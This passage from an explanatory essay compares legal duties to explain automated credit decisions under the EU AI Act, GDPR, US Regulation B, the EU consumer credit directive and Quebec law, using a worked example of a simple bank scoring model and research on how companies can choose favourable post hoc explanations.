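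Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, trace Article 86 of the EU AI Act to a late amendment by the European Parliament. The European Commission's original proposal had no similar provision. They confirm that the article covers systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. In their view, it also reaches further than the GDPR, because it applies even if a human made the decision, as long as the system could substantially influence the result. A loan officer who read the model's recommendation and then considered the case herself would probably still owe the applicant an explanation.

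Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. After the ruling in CK's case, it may add little when a bank's model makes a decision without human involvement.

### When the two duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices.

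The postponed duties include those in Article 13, so a supplier of credit-scoring software has until December 2027 to comply with them. The Omnibus didn't amend Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

It is unclear whether the applicant has a right to an explanation before December 2027. Her right depends on the bank's model being a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. Article 86 may therefore cover nothing until that date. It could also be read as already covering her, because the annex lists credit scoring and legislators would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

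Even after that date, the Act may not entitle her to an explanation. The Omnibus exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new duties apply, unless someone later changes the system's design significantly. As worded, the exemption covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, so it seems to include Article 86. A bank that installed its model in 2027 and left the design alone might never owe her an explanation under the Act. Public authorities get no such indefinite exemption, but they and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply.

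### The European standards

EU legislators expected technical standards to fill in much of the AI Act's detail. If a company follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the Act.

The standards are late, which legislators gave as one reason for the postponement. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up their publication. If a draft gets a positive result in public consultation, the organisations can publish it without the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

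The first standard supporting the Act came out in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that the Commission published the standard's reference on 14 October 2026.

The imaginary bank's supplier can therefore already follow a harmonised standard for quality management, but that standard isn't meant to settle what a loan officer must be able to understand about a model's output. The Omnibus also calls on the Commission to publish guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. The Commission will have to choose between the readings of "interpret" in those guidelines, or leave the choice to suppliers and eventually the courts.

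### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to explain refusals long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "specific reasons" or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal" reasons. A lender can't just tell her she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

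Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. It must name a factor even if the applicant won't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the lender's model used capital letters in applicants' names, the lender would have to tell the applicant so. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

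The duty therefore strictly requires reasons to be faithful to the decision, but requires little to help the applicant understand it. "Payment record" could be an adequate reason in a notice, even though it wouldn't tell the applicant what to do next. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

It also suggests two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. As with Shapley values, the result depends on what the applicant is compared with.

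Suppose 100 people have applied to the bank. Forty had a stable income and scored exactly three points, 36 of them because of a clean payment record and four because of a guarantor. The other 60 had no stable income. Fifty of these had a guarantor but had missed payments, and ten had nothing in their favour. The refused applicant scored zero for her payment record and zero for having no guarantor.

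| Comparison | Average points for payment record | Average points for guarantor | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 0.90 | 0.10 | Payment record |
| Everyone who applied | 0.36 | 0.54 | Guarantor |

Both methods are acceptable, but they rank different reasons highest. Under the first method, the bank might decide the guarantor was too minor to mention. The applicant would then receive an accurate notice that left out the easiest way to get a loan.

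### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

Regulators wrote this commentary for scorecards, which assign points to each factor separately. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there may be no separate score to compare with an average.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender couldn't use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender relying on them had to be able to check their accuracy.

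The regulation comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for refusal. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the list if it wasn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm turned down an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably wouldn't be good enough.

Neither circular is in effect now. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars (2025) includes the 2023 one among the 67 documents that the agency withdrew together. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned in part that companies had no legitimate interest in relying on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

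The Act and Regulation B remain in force after the withdrawal. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. But the withdrawal removed the agency's clear statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from these requirements. The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers who represent consumers, argues that those lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025). A judge may find the reasoning persuasive, but a lender can now reply that the agency no longer endorses it.

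### Two other laws

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. It also covers ordinary loans whether or not the lender's software counts as high-risk AI, so it may be more useful to applicants than Article 86 of the AI Act.

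Since September 2023, a Quebec business that makes a decision about a person solely by automated processing must, if the person asks, disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. To a programmer, the parameters of the bank's score are its three weights and its threshold. A lawyer might read "parameters" as something closer to criteria, which would let the bank withhold the numbers.

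### What the bank would have to tell the applicant

Under the three formal definitions, the refused applicant received a sufficient reason, a counterfactual and a set of Shapley values. Article 13 gives her no right to any of them, because it protects deployers. The table shows how well each answer would probably satisfy three of the other laws if the bank sent it alone. It also includes the bank's rule in ordinary English.

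| Answer | GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You had missed payments and no guarantor" | Doubtful, because it doesn't reveal that the bank used her income | Gives the main elements but not the model's role | Satisfies it |
| "A clean payment record or a guarantor would have changed the result" | Close to what the Court suggested, but also leaves out her income | Doesn't give the model's role | Probably satisfies it, since it identifies both reasons |
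| "Income +5/24, payments −7/24, guarantor −7/24" | Mentions all three facts, but few people would understand it | Probably not clear enough | Identifies the right reasons, with numbers nobody needs |
| "We lend to people with a stable income who also have a clean payment record or a guarantor" | Probably satisfies it, if the bank adds what its records show about her | Doesn't give the model's role | Doesn't state which conditions she failed |

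The bank could satisfy all three laws by sending her a short letter, without anyone having to settle what an explanation is. The letter would state that a computer model made the decision, list the three facts the model used and what the bank's records showed for each, and add that she would have got the loan with either a clean payment record or a guarantor.

That is possible because the bank's model is simple. If the bank had a neural network that used hundreds of facts, it couldn't fit the whole procedure into a letter and would have to choose what to leave out.

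### When the company chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues think this choice makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for most legal purposes. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A company that makes skin cancer detection software wants its explanations to help doctors. A bank that refuses a loan knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to prefer one she can't contest.

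People often have a reason to be honest with each other because they will need to be believed again, and someone who gives false explanations loses trust over time. This does little to keep the bank honest with the applicant, who may deal with it only once and usually can't test what it tells her.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. If so, a dishonest bank might not have to lie about why its model made a decision. They trained a model on census data with 12 facts about each person, then applied four explanation methods, all with access to the same model and data, to its prediction for one individual. A version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first fact, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth.

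A company can also influence the explanation by adjusting the method's settings, choosing the group of people with whom the method compares the customer, or training a model whose decisions have a slightly different pattern. An outside examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, but several conflicting explanations could all pass. Bordt and colleagues think the examiner would usually do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that if society isn't willing to give companies this much discretion, it should forbid black boxes for these decisions and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

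A formal definition in the law would limit a bank's discretion over how it explains its lending model. If legislators prescribed one method, its settings and the comparison group, two inspectors would get the same explanation for the same model. But the bank would still choose the model, so it could train ten networks that predict repayment equally well and use the one whose explanations under that method looked most acceptable.

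### The case for leaving the terms open

Legislators often use undefined words. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, but no statute lists what that involves on an icy road at night. Courts decide case by case, and later courts and drivers learn from their decisions. On this view, "meaningful information" is an ordinary legal term that courts needed to clarify through a few cases.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice first compared the words for "meaningful" information in different translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it should be important. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then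 considered the information's purpose and concluded that people need to understand the reasons for a decision in order to contest it.

Computer scientists would be unlikely to define a term this way, but the definition is quite demanding. It requires the explanation to be relevant, intelligible and accurate about what the company did.

Open terms can also accommodate ideas that didn't exist when legislators chose them. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell published their proposal for counterfactual explanations in 2017, and SHAP appeared the same year. If the GDPR had prescribed the best technical method of 2016, the Court could hardly have suggested in 2025 that a company might describe which changes would have altered the result. By contrast, the instructions in the American commentary on scorecards are clear for the bank's score but hard to apply to a neural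 network.

Precise rules can also invite box-ticking. If a law required a Shapley value for every fact, the bank could comply by sending the applicant three fractions. Vague duties have the same problem, so the risk of box-ticking is a weaker argument for open terms than it may seem. If the law required only "meaningful information", the bank could paste the same reassuring paragraph into every letter. Edwards and Veale, whom Bordt and colleagues cite, warned that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply without helping anyone.

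The comparison with reasonable care has a limit. A judge knows roughly how a careful driver behaves and can hear from witnesses, but somebody has to examine the network to find out whether it used the applicant's postcode.

EU authorities do have that power. The GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need from a company, and after the 2025 ruling a company can't withhold it from them as a trade secret. With access to the bank's model, an inspector could test several kinds of explanation without an agreed definition. If the bank claims that a guarantor would have got the applicant the loan, the inspector can add one to her file and run the model again. If the bank denies using her postcode, the inspector can change the postcode and see whether any decisions change. Such tests could prove a company's explanation wrong. In CK's case, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's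 information was wrong, because it contradicted the agency's actual assessment of her.

Relying on the courts is slow, however. More than five years passed between the Austrian federal court's decision in CK's favour and the EU Court of Justice's ruling, which the Austrian court then still had to apply. Few people would litigate for that long over a €10 phone contract. Regulators can issue guidance much faster, but they can also withdraw it in a day, as the CFPB did.

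Access to the model also doesn't help an inspector when an explanation is true but unhelpful. Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record. An inspector who reruns the model will confirm this. To fault the bank for not mentioning the guarantor, the inspector needs a rule about which true statements the bank must include. A court might decide that a "meaningful" explanation had to mention the guarantor, since the applicant can find one sooner than she can erase her missed payments. But until a court has decided such a case, the bank can reasonably claim that it didn't know this was required.
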